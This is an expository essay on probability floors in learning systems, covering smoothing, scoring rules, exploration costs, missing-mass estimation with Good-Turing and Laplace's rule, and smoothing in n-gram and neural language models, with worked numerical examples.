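# Probability floors in learning systems: what they make estimable and what they cost

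## What a probability floor is and how its costs are measured

A probability floor is a rule that keeps a learner from giving an outcome, hypothesis or action a probability below a set minimum. A learner here is anything that revises its probabilities or choices as data come in, such as a weather service, a spelling corrector or a program that decides which headline a website shows. Many fields use floors under different names. Engineers who build language models "smooth" their word counts so that a phrase missing from the training text still gets some probability. Statisticians quote Cromwell's rule, a warning against giving probability zero to anything that could be true. Programs that learn by trial and error often take a random action a small fraction of the time (epsilon-greedy learning), in case an option is better than it looks.

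A probability of zero is hard to undo. Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying it by a factor that reflects the evidence, so a probability of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. Likewise, a learner that gives an action probability zero never takes it and so gets no data about it. A floor keeps these probabilities above zero, which lets the learner revise them later. The downside of a floor depends on whether the probability describes the world or the learner's own conduct.

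### Predictions and actions

A prediction floor is a lower limit on the probabilities a learner reports. It makes a prediction less accurate whenever the true probability is below the floor. For example, if a forecaster may never report less than 1 in 1,000, and an event's true probability is 1 in a million, the forecaster will report 1 in 1,000, which is too high by a factor of a thousand.

An action floor is a minimum probability that the learner takes a given action. For example, a news site might use a random number generator to choose headlines, giving each candidate at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being shown to a visitor. The site knows this probability exactly because it sets it. But it loses clicks when it shows visitors headlines that it already expects to do badly. When the action is a drug dose or a command to a machine, the floor can lead to an injury.

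A standard way to set either kind of floor is to mix the learner's probabilities with a uniform distribution:

p′ = (1 − e)p + e/K

Here p is the original probability of one of K outcomes, e is a number between 0 and 1, and p′ is the probability after mixing. With four outcomes and e = 0.04, an outcome at zero rises to 0.01 and an outcome at 0.9 falls to 0.874. The total stays at 1 because the formula takes 4 percent of every outcome's probability and divides it equally among them. The floor is e/K, so it falls as the number of outcomes grows, and no floor that applies to all K outcomes can exceed 1/K. When the outcomes are actions, a learner can apply the formula by choosing uniformly at random among the K actions with probability e and choosing as before otherwise.

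Some guarantees require only that each probability be above zero, which is a much weaker condition than a fixed minimum. If a learner tries a doubtful action with probability 1/t² in round t, the probability is always above zero, yet the expected number of tries over an infinite future is about 1.6, including the certain one in round one. With a fixed floor of 0.01, the expected number is at least 100 in the first 10,000 rounds and keeps growing. A fixed floor also limits how large the other probabilities can get. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) uses m actions that each have probability at least e, so none can exceed 1 − (m − 1)e. With ten actions and a floor of 0.01, the maximum is 0.91, so two policies (rules for choosing actions) that both meet the floor can differ by at most a factor of 91 in how likely they are to take any one action.

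### Scoring a prediction

Log loss and the Brier score both measure how wrong a forecast is, and lower is better for both. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a forecast of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

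The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, which means that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other report does worse. The expected loss in score from reporting p when the true probability is q is then a natural measure of the report's error. For the Brier score, it is the squared distance (q − p)². For log loss, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is not symmetric in q and p.

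| True probability | Report | Expected excess log loss | Expected excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00099 nats | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0059 nats | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | infinite | 0.000001 |

The top row shows the penalty for a floor of 1 in 1,000 when the event is really far rarer. The other two rows show errors that such a floor prevents. The log loss penalty is about six times as large for the understatement in the middle row as for the overstatement in the top row, while the Brier penalty is the same for both. The infinity appears because the logarithmic score, which *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) uses for yes-or-no forecasts, is infinite whenever an event happens after a forecast of zero, so one such event makes the average infinite.

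Which score to trust depends on the decisions the forecast is used for. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) shows that any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule. In its example, a traveler can take a ride, worth 4 in any weather, or walk, worth 10 on a clear day and 2 in snow. Walking is better when the chance of snow is below 3/4, so a floor of 1 in 1,000 doesn't affect that decision. A floor does harm when the decision threshold lies between the true probability and the floor. For example, insurance that costs $1 and covers a loss of $10,000 is worth buying, on average, if the probability of the loss is above 1 in 10,000. If the true probability is 1 in a million but the floor raises the learner's estimate to 1 in 1,000, the learner buys the insurance and loses 99 cents on average.

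Gneiting and Raftery present Mark Schervish's earlier theorem that a proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted sum over decision thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. People whose decisions depend on rare disasters therefore have good reason to look at log loss, because the Brier score can hide large differences in how well forecasters predict such events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and none about the coin-flips has an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the 5 percent base rate for the rare events, but lowers the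 coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.1, which is the better score because lower is better.

Under the mixture formula, a floor adds at most −ln(1 − e) to the log loss on any forecast, because p′ is never below (1 − e)p. This is about 0.01 nats when e is 0.01. The floor also limits each loss to ln(K/e), or 5.3 nats with two outcomes and the same e. Requiring only that every probability be above zero keeps each loss finite but sets no such limit.

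A programmer can also apply the floor to the score instead of the forecast. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to forecast events and examine a log score that treats any probability under 0.001 as 0.001. That score is no longer proper, because a forecaster can sometimes score better by misreporting a probability. If the true chance is 0.0005, reporting zero instead gains about 0.0005 nats on average, since the penalty is the same for both reports if the event happens and zero scores slightly better if it doesn't. Their main experiments use the Brier score, which needs no floor. *RCProb* (2026) likewise reports the Brier score beside log loss because the Brier score does not depend on numerical clipping, the trimming of extreme probabilities before taking their logarithm.

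A prediction floor can improve the log score when, as is common, the record of outcomes contains mistakes. Paleka and colleagues suppose that each recorded answer is wrong with probability h and that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, a forecaster who clamps every report to the range from t to 1 − t, with t = 2h/(1 + 2h), gets a better expected log score than one who reports the true probabilities. The best t is about 0.02 at an error rate of 1 percent and about 0.09 at 5 percent. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5 percent when an AI search tool settles the questions. The floor helps because an event with probability p is recorded as a "yes" with probability (1 − 2h)p + h, which is the mixture formula for two outcomes with e = 2h. A forecast mixed this way gives the exact probability of a recorded "yes" rather than the probability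 of the event itself.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a learner assigns a probability of 0.001 to each of a million events whose true chance is 1 in a million, its forecasts imply 1,000 occurrences when the expected number is one. Yet each forecast is off by less than 0.001, which will not show on a chart that sorts forecasts into ten-percent bins.

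Good calibration is also easy to achieve. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 percent to each of the rest. The second forecast is more useful but worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won rather than the predicted one in ten. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead of the first, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

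*Proper Calibeating* (2026) explains this by splitting the score into two parts. The calibration part measures how far each forecast is from the average outcome on the occasions when it was issued. The refinement part measures how far individual outcomes are from those averages, and it falls when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The first forecaster's score of 0.0099 is all refinement, while the second's is about 0.0005 calibration and 0.008 refinement. A floor imposed by clamping raises every forecast below the minimum to the same number, so it can worsen both parts. The mixture formula changes every forecast but keeps different forecasts different, so any damage is to calibration alone.

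### Betting against a floor

Exploitability is the possibility of profiting from a learner, on average or for certain, by betting against its stated probabilities. Suppose a learner will buy a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to its stated probability. If its floor is 1 in 1,000 and the event's true chance is 1 in a million, it pays a tenth of a cent for a ticket worth a ten-thousandth of a cent, losing 99.9 percent of its stake on average. The learner may still win on any given ticket, and the seller needs some reason to think the event is rarer than the floor.

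A second bet against the learner requires no knowledge of the true probabilities. In a raffle with 2,000 numbers, exactly one will win. If the learner applies its floor to each number separately, it will buy all 2,000 tickets at $0.001 each, paying $2 for a certain $1. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The loss occurs because the learner's stated probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. The mixture formula prevents this because its probabilities always add up to 1, so with 2,000 outcomes its floor cannot exceed 1 in 2,000. It does not prevent the average loss on tickets for events rarer than the floor.

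Real markets show both kinds of mispricing, though a floor need not be the cause. On Polymarket, where people trade shares in the outcomes of events, the prices of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes should total $1. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where they did not. On Kalshi, a licensed American prediction market, prices run in whole cents from 1 to 99. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examines more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025 and reports that buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money. Small errors in probability can cause large percentage losses at such low prices. For example, buyers of 5-cent contracts that win 3 percent of the time lose 40 percent of their money on average. In the paper's model, modest disagreement among traders and a slight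 tendency to overstate small probabilities are enough to produce the pattern, so the one-cent minimum may have little to do with it.

Traders on the other side of such trades earn much less than these losses suggest. Bürgi and colleagues calculate that a 95-cent contract that wins 98 percent of the time returns 3.1 percent before fees. A trader who sells to the floored learner at 1 in 1,000 must put up 99.9 cents to gain a tenth of a cent. A stated probability can therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still be hardly worth betting against, unless the learner will buy many contracts.

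### What an action floor costs and what it makes estimable

None of these scores measures the cost of an action floor, because the stated probability is true. The usual measure is regret, the gap between what a learner achieved and what a stated benchmark, such as the best fixed choice, would have achieved. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) describes the classic setting. A gambler faces K slot machines and must divide the plays between exploration, trying each machine to find the best, and exploitation, playing the machine that seems to pay best.

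Suppose the best of ten machines pays $1 a play on average and the other nine pay 50 cents. A gambler who already knows the best machine but still picks one at random on 10 percent of plays (e = 0.1) will play a worse machine 9 percent of the time. That costs 4.5 cents a play on average, or $450 over 10,000 plays. With a fixed floor, regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of plays, even after the gambler has nothing left to learn. Regret also applies to predictions that somebody acts on. Wang and Yu compare the total payoff from following a series of forecasts with the payoff of the best single action in hindsight.

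The gambler gets data in return. A quantity is estimable if the learner can learn it to useful accuracy from the data it will get. A learner sees rewards only for the actions it takes, and it takes some far more often than others, so raw reward totals are misleading. Inverse-probability weighting removes this selection bias by dividing each observed reward by the probability of taking the action that produced it.

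Let e now stand for the probability of one particular action, and let μ be its average reward, which the learner wants to know. In each round the learner writes down the reward divided by e if it took the action, and 0 if it took another. After n rounds it averages the entries. The average is correct in expectation, since a chance e of writing down μ/e on average comes to μ. The price is noise. If each reward is 0 or 1, a single entry has variance μ/e − μ², and the average of n entries has variance

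(μ/e − μ²)/n, or roughly μ/(ne) when e is small.

The variance therefore grows like 1/e, and the error depends mainly on ne, the expected number of times the learner takes the action. Ten thousand rounds at e = 0.01 yield about 100 useful observations. For μ = 0.5, the typical error is then 0.07, against 0.005 if the learner had taken the action in every round. At e = 0.0001, the expected number of observations falls to one and the typical error rises to 0.7, which is too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1. Even at e = 0.01, the weighted estimate is less accurate than a plain average of exactly 100 rewards, which would have an error of 0.05, because the number of times the learner takes the action varies.

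Often the goal is to evaluate a whole policy that the learner did not follow. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) examines a sum over all actions, in which each term is the action's squared probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy, which collected the data. The sum equals 1 when the two policies are the same and exceeds 1 otherwise, and the variance of the estimate rises with it. If the new policy always takes an action that the old policy took 1 percent of the time, the sum is 100. If the new policy splits its choices equally between that action and one that the old policy took 99 percent of the time, the sum is about 25.

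A doubly robust estimator combines the weighting with a model that predicts rewards, and it usually has less noise. But *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) proves that its variance lies between two constants divided by the probability of the action, so it still grows as 1/e when the action becomes rare. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) finds the same divergence and proposes different weights that keep the variance bounded. However, trimming and modified weighting typically change the population that the estimate describes, as *DOLCE* (2025) points out. The estimate is more stable, but it describes the cases where the learner has data, which may be of little help if the rare cases were the ones of interest. Where the probability was exactly zero, the data contain no information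 about the reward, and any estimate has to come from assumptions.

The method also requires the learner to draw its actions with the probabilities it records. Suppose a program logs a probability of 0.01 for an action it actually took with probability 0.0001. Each observed reward should be weighted by 10,000 but is weighted by only 100, so the estimate is a hundredth of the true value, and more data will not correct it.

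## Estimating the chance of something never yet observed

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day on record. A learner that reports observed frequencies would assign zero probability to a day without a sunrise. Laplace wanted a number above zero that the record could justify. He took the record to cover 5,000 years, or about 1.8 million days, and put the odds on another sunrise at about 1.8 million to 1.

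### The rule of succession

Laplace assumed that the sun rises each day with some fixed but unknown probability p, and that before any data every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After s successes in n trials, it makes the probability of success on the next trial

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This formula, called the rule of succession, is the average of p after updating by Bayes' rule. That average is the integral of p^(s+1)(1 − p)^(n−s) divided by the integral of p^s(1 − p)^(n−s), both taken from 0 to 1.

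The same result follows without calculus. A point lands at random on a line from 0 to 1, and its position is p. Each trial drops another random point, which counts as a success if it lands to the left of p. This happens with probability p. After n trials, the n + 1 points divide the line into n + 2 gaps. The next point is equally likely to land in any of the gaps, because every left-to-right order of the points is equally likely. If s trials succeeded, s + 1 of the gaps lie to the left of p, so the next trial succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2).

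Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of a failure tomorrow after n sunrises and no failures is 1/(n + 2). Laplace did not believe this figure for the sun, and he added that the odds of a sunrise are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule suits a learner who knows only the counts and that both outcomes are possible.

The estimate also depends on how the learner divides up the possibilities. With K possible outcomes and a uniform prior over all ways of sharing probability among them, the estimate for outcome j is (N_j + 1)/(n + K), where N_j is the number of times it has occurred in n observations. If a learner distinguishes ten ways for the sun to fail to rise instead of one, the same evidence gives a total probability of failure of 10/(n + 11) instead of 1/(n + 2), which is nearly ten times as high when n is large.

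### Adding one, or one half, to every count

Additive smoothing replaces the 1 in Laplace's rule with any positive constant c:

(N_j + c)/(n + cK).

The learner acts as if it had seen each outcome c times before any data arrived. This is equivalent to mixing the observed frequencies with a uniform distribution given weight e = cK/(n + cK). The floor is c/(n + cK), so it falls as n grows.

The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator uses c = 1/2. It corresponds to a prior that gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, and its main justification comes from data compression. A good code stores an outcome of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so the length of a compressed file in bits is about the total log loss of the predictions used to compress it. A file of 1,000 zeros takes 10.0 bits with predictions from Laplace's rule and 5.8 with the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator, compared with none for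 someone who knew in advance that every entry was zero.

*Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008) gives a bound on the length of the add-half code. For any sequence of n symbols, with K possible symbols, the code is at most ((K − 1)/2) log₂ n + log₂ K bits longer than the code from the best fixed probabilities. When K is 2, the limit is ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, which is about 6 bits for a sequence of 1,000 symbols and 11 bits for a million. The extra length per symbol therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows.

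The guarantee holds for any sequence, even one an adversary picks. It limits regret relative to the best fixed set of probabilities in hindsight, but that benchmark can be poor. If a file alternates between zero and one, the best fixed probability is 1/2, which takes a full bit per symbol, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every symbol. The guarantee also covers only the total, so individual predictions may be far off.

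No other method can improve much on this worst case. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) reports Krichevsky's proof that every predictor has some source of data on which its expected total of extra bits is at least ((K − 1)/2) log n, give or take a constant. Laplace's rule can need about twice as many. It does poorly when symbols are rare or absent, but on a file of 500 zeros and 500 ones it does slightly better than add-half (4.7 extra bits against 5.3).

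### The share of outcomes seen exactly once

Both rules require the learner to know K, which it often doesn't. Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* gives the example of a person who logs the first thousand birds in a garden and sees 30 species, including 58 blackbirds and several species only once. The natural estimate of the probability of a blackbird is 58/1,000. But if every species is assigned its observed frequency, no probability is left for a nightingale that visits occasionally but wasn't logged.

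The total true probability of everything not yet observed is the missing mass. I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953, based on his work with Alan Turing on the German Enigma cipher. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is

F₁/n,

where F₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If ten of the thousand birds were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird is of a new species is about 1 percent.

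Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, derive the formula by leaving out one observation at a time. In the bird log, this means removing one bird and checking whether its species appears among the other 999. If it doesn't, the bird would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. This happens exactly when its species occurs once in the full log, so repeating the test for every bird gives F₁ surprises in n tests.

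The estimate F₁/n, where F₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n observations, is slightly too high on average. A kind with probability p is absent from n observations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass (the total probability of the unseen kinds) is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected value of F₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations. This exceeds the expected missing mass after n observations by at most 1/n.

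Random error is larger. Acharya, Bao and colleagues calculate in *Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass* that the estimate's mean squared error is about 0.608/n in the worst case, a typical error of 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 observations. They also show that no estimator can have a worst-case error below about 0.570/n, even if all the kinds that exist are equally common, so another estimator could reduce the worst-case error only slightly.

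The chance of seeing something new is harder to estimate from a small sample. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example with 15 observations in which three kinds were seen exactly once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20 percent. One more such kind would raise it to 27 percent, and one fewer would lower it to 13 percent. They propose moving the estimate towards 50 percent when it rests heavily on single sightings, though in this example that changes it only to 20.4 percent. In their synthetic tests, the correction estimated missing mass about as well as plain Good-Turing.

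Good-Turing is not itself a floor, because its estimate is zero when no kind occurs exactly once, as in the sunrise record. The correction by Vipulanandan and colleagues does not change a zero estimate. The extended formula, which estimates the total probability of all kinds seen k times as (k + 1)F₍ₖ₊₁₎/n, has a similar problem. Its estimate for blackbirds, seen 58 times, depends on how many species appeared exactly 59 times. If none did, as is likely, the formula gives blackbirds a probability of zero. *Instance Optimal Learning* (2015) points out that this happens for most large counts. Practitioners therefore use Good-Turing for rare kinds and observed frequencies for common ones.

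### A worked comparison

Suppose a learner knows that 10,000 kinds are possible and has made 1,000 observations. These cover 50 kinds, 20 of which occurred exactly once. The table compares three estimates. For Good-Turing, we assume that the 9,950 unseen kinds share the missing mass equally and the seen kinds share the rest in proportion to their counts.

| Method | Each unseen kind | All unseen kinds | A kind seen 200 times |
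|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | 1 in 11,000 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Add one half | 1 in 12,000 | 83% | 3.3% |
| Good-Turing | about 1 in 500,000 | 2% | 19.6% |

Assigning a probability of 1 in 11,000 to a kind that never occurs is an error of less than 0.01 percentage points, which hardly matters by itself. But the probabilities of all 9,950 such kinds add up to 9,950/11,000, or about 0.90. Add-one in effect adds 10,000 imaginary observations to the 1,000 real ones, so e in the mixture formula is 0.91. If the true missing mass is 2 percent, the expected excess log loss is at least 2.2 nats per prediction, because the kinds that keep occurring have lost about nine-tenths of their probability.

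The learner saw only 50 different kinds in 1,000 observations, which was already evidence that the prior was wrong. A uniform prior over all ways of sharing probability among 10,000 kinds implies that 1,000 observations should cover about 909 different kinds, even though such a prior sounds like ignorance. The add-half prior implies about 870.

Add-one's assumption is sometimes roughly right. If a computer picks four-digit codes at random, all 10,000 are equally likely, and 1,000 picks will cover about 950 of them. The true missing mass is then about 90 percent, and add-one gives an estimate of 82 percent. Good-Turing gives 90 percent, because about 905 of the codes will have come up exactly once. Good-Turing can be right in both cases because it estimates the missing mass from the data, whereas add-one's estimate depends mostly on K.

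Good-Turing assumes that past and future observations are independent draws from the same distribution. Nightingales are summer visitors to Britain, so a log of birds kept there in January is a poor guide to the chance of seeing a new species in May. Recording errors can also inflate the estimate, because each misspelled name looks like a kind seen once.

A learner can estimate the missing mass within a group, such as unseen birds of prey, by counting the birds of prey seen exactly once and dividing by n. Feldman and colleagues prove that this works for a group fixed in advance but can fail badly for a group chosen after looking at the data. An extreme case is the group "species I saw exactly once". No unseen species belongs to it, so its missing mass is zero, but the estimate is F₁/n.

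### Zero events in n trials

Many practical questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a patient has a severe reaction to a drug. If none of n patients has had one, the add-one estimate of the probability is 1/(n + 2) and the add-half estimate is 0.5/(n + 1). Doctors and engineers often quote 3/n, known as the rule of three, which is an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the probability rather than an estimate of it.

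*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives an upper bound on the probability θ of an event that has not occurred in n independent trials. The chance of seeing no events is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and using the approximation ln(1 − θ) ≈ −θ gives θ ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, which is almost exactly 3/n. If θ were higher, at least one event would occur in n trials more than 95 percent of the time.

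| Trials without an event | Add-one estimate | Add-half estimate | 95% upper bound (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 30% (exact: 26%) |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

The two estimates are best guesses under their priors, while the rule of three gives an upper bound, the highest probability that is still plausible given the data, so all three can be correct at once. Under Laplace's uniform prior, for example, the average value of θ after n trials without an event is 1/(n + 2), and there is a 95 percent probability that θ is below about 3/(n + 1). Someone deciding whether a drug is safe enough may want the bound, but a forecaster who reports it as the probability of the event will usually overestimate.

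An upper bound that holds for one outcome chosen in advance must be raised to cover many outcomes at once with the same confidence. Painsky gives the example of 58 new cancer cases in 2006 among Maori women and girls under 30 in New Zealand. Health officials distinguished 75 types of cancer, 38 of which did not occur. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 5.2 percent for a single type chosen in advance. To cover all 75 types at once with 95 percent confidence, the standard correction divides the 5 percent error allowance by 75, which raises the bound to 12.6 percent. A finer classification would raise it further. Painsky derives a bound that holds for every unseen type at once and does not depend on how many there are. For 58 cases it is about 8.9 percent.

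Add-one, by contrast, gives each missing type a probability of 1/133, or 0.75 percent, and all 38 together 29 percent. Multiplying Painsky's bound by 38 would give more than 300 percent. The product can exceed 100 percent because the bound limits how common any one missing type could be, and the types could not all be that common at once.

A learner can also use an estimate closer to the bound. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) studies a rule that adds to each count either 1 or ln(1/δ)/K, whichever is larger, where K is the number of possible outcomes. Choosing a small δ keeps the risk of a large error low. With two outcomes and δ = 0.001, the rule adds about 3.5 to each count, so the estimate after n trials without an event is about 3.5/(n + 7). The reasoning resembles the rule of three. An outcome with probability ln(1/δ)/n will fail to appear in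 n trials with probability about δ, and the larger constant limits the error when that happens. However, it also makes the estimate worse on ordinary samples.

### What holds when the number of outcomes is large

The compression guarantee for add-half becomes useless when the alphabet size K is large compared with the number of symbols n. For 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 10,000, it allows about 50 extra bits per symbol. A code that simply stores each symbol's index needs only 14 bits per symbol.

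Alon Orlitsky, Narayana Santhanam and Junan Zhang looked for a guarantee that does not depend on K in *Always Good Turing* (2003). They changed the task so that the learner predicts either a particular symbol it has already seen or "something new", without saying which new symbol it will be. They then defined an estimator's attenuation, which compares the average probability per symbol that the estimator gives to a long sequence with the highest average that any distribution gives. The attenuation is the largest possible ratio of that highest average to the estimator's, so 1 is ideal.

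Some common estimators have infinite attenuation. Suppose a learner adds one to the count of every symbol it has seen and gives "something new" a count of one. If 1,000 symbols in a row have all been different, it gives another new symbol a probability of only 1 in 2,001. That probability falls towards zero if every later symbol is also new, whereas a distribution over a vast number of equally likely symbols would give a new symbol a probability close to 1. Orlitsky, Santhanam and Zhang proved that Good-Turing has a low attenuation, though above 1, and constructed another estimator whose attenuation is exactly 1. In the long run, no distribution gives a sequence a higher probability per symbol than their estimator does. Like the add-half guarantee, this applies to every sequence, but only in the limit of very long ones.

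Later work asked how quickly an estimator can approach the best performance, and returned to the original task of giving each symbol its own probability. One difficulty is that add-constant rules look good by the usual theoretical standard, the expected excess log loss on the least favorable distribution. Mourtada bounds this loss for add-one by ln(1 + (K − 1)/(n + 1)), or 2.4 nats in the example with 10,000 kinds. Orlitsky and Suresh (2015), in *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, cite a result that the best possible value is about ln(K/n) when K is much larger than n, or 2.3 nats in the same example. Add-one is close to optimal when probability is spread thinly over thousands of kinds, because no estimator can learn such a distribution from 1,000 observations. But it does about as badly when 50 kinds account for nearly everything, a much easier problem.

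Orlitsky and Suresh therefore compare estimators with a rival that is given the full list of true probabilities but not which symbol each one belongs to. They prove that a refined version of Good-Turing comes within about 1/√n of this rival's expected log loss, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many symbols there are.

Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, show that the gap can be reduced to about n^(−2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors, but no further. The usual combination of Good-Turing for rare symbols and observed frequencies for common ones cannot reach this rate, but their method does. It finds the prior that best explains the whole set of counts and then applies Bayes' rule, so the data determine how much probability rare symbols get. The method was more accurate than Good-Turing in tests on the words of *Hamlet* and on US census surnames. Good-Turing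 was better at small sample sizes on some simulated data with a few very common symbols and many rare ones.

A prior can also come from related data. Han and colleagues learned one from *Hamlet* and used it to estimate word frequencies in Shakespeare's 38 other plays from a 20 percent sample of each. Their estimates beat Good-Turing's on 32 plays. The prior did not work well on *The Lord of the Rings*.

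Even this method needs a small floor for its proof, because without one it can give unseen symbols an exponentially small probability. Han and colleagues add at most 1/K to the expected count of each unseen symbol. Across all 10,000 kinds in the earlier example, this adds at most one imaginary observation, while add-one adds 10,000. They left the floor out of their experiments and report that it makes little difference in practice.

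## Smoothing in language models, from word counts to neural networks

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Before neural networks became standard, most language models were n-gram models, which estimate these probabilities by counting short word sequences. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it. If "a bowl of hot" occurs 20 times in the training text and "soup" comes next in 12 of them, the model gives "soup" a probability of 0.6.

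Plain counting fails on new text because most word sequences never occur in training. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, and a trillion words of text can contain only a tiny fraction of them. Many of the missing sequences are good English. If "porridge" never followed "a bowl of hot" in training, the model gives it a probability of zero there, and one zero-probability word makes the log loss of a whole test document infinite. If the four-word context never occurred in training, the model has no counts to divide and makes no prediction.

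### Falling back on shorter contexts

As in the earlier example with 10,000 kinds, adding one to every count would remove the zeros but give unseen words far too much probability. It would also make "porridge" and "Angeles" equally likely after "a bowl of hot".

A shorter context is a better source of information. "Porridge" may have followed "of hot", or just "hot", many times. In 1987 Slava Katz published a method, called backing off, that takes a little probability from the words that did follow the long context and shares it among the rest, in proportion to their probabilities in the next shorter context. Unseen words still get a probability above zero, but that probability now depends on the word and the context.

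Kenneth Church and William Gale measured how much probability to take. In 1991 they compared two samples of newswire text, each of 22 million words. Word pairs that occurred four times in one sample occurred 3.23 times on average in the other, and pairs with any count from two to nine lost roughly three-quarters of a count. Kneser-Ney smoothing, from 1995, therefore subtracts a constant d from every count. In its interpolated form, the probability of word w after word v is

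max(c(v,w) − d, 0)/c(v) + [d × N(v)/c(v)] × P(w).

Here c(v,w) is the number of times w followed v, c(v) is the number of times any word followed v, and N(v) is the number of different words that followed v. The term in square brackets is the share of probability that the discount frees. With d = 0.75, the discount frees 30 percent for a context that occurred 100 times with 40 different followers, but only 3 percent if the context had four different followers. Like Good-Turing, the method assigns more probability to new words in contexts where many different words have already appeared.

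Kneser-Ney bases the fallback probability P(w) on how many different words came before w, rather than on how often w occurred. Suppose "Angeles" occurs 1,000 times, always after "Los", and "porridge" occurs 50 times, after 30 different words. In an unfamiliar context, raw frequency would make "Angeles" 20 times as likely as "porridge", while Kneser-Ney makes "porridge" 30 times as likely as "Angeles". Stanley Chen and Joshua Goodman compared the main smoothing methods in the late 1990s and found that a modified version of Kneser-Ney consistently did best.

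### Why a neural network never outputs zero

A neural language model computes a score ℓ for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / [exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_K)].

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive, unless the computer rounds the result down to zero. But softmax doesn't set a fixed minimum. A token that scores 20 below the top token is about 2 billionths as likely, and one that scores 40 below is far less likely than that.

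Training determines how low these probabilities go. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out that to get a low log loss on new text, a model must either identify exactly which words are impossible in each context, which is very hard, or hedge by giving every word some probability. They suggest that models also hedge because many are trained on each document only once, so every training step tests them on unfamiliar text.

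Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture:

P(x | context) = λ P*(x | context) + (1 − λ) Q(x | context).

P is the model's distribution, P* is the true distribution of the next word, and Q is close to uniform over the vocabulary. The weight λ depends on the context but is always close to 1. This is the mixture formula for a floor, with e = 1 − λ, except that nobody chose e and Q need not be exactly uniform. The equation is an idealization, since a real network also makes errors unrelated to a uniform distribution.

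### How small probabilities add up in a long text

A floor that helps a model score text can ruin the text it generates. Sampling from the model emits each token with the probability the model assigns it, so the prediction floor also becomes an action floor, a minimum probability of emitting each token.

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the damage with a 5-gram model. Without smoothing, the model wrote text that wandered from topic to topic but was coherent over short stretches. When they mixed in a uniform distribution, a passage about a medical disorder turned into a string of unrelated words. The model had sampled a word that never followed the previous four in training. The next context included that stray word, so the model had no counts for that context and could only pick another word at random. A model that backs off to shorter contexts is more likely to recover, because it can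 predict from just the last word or two.

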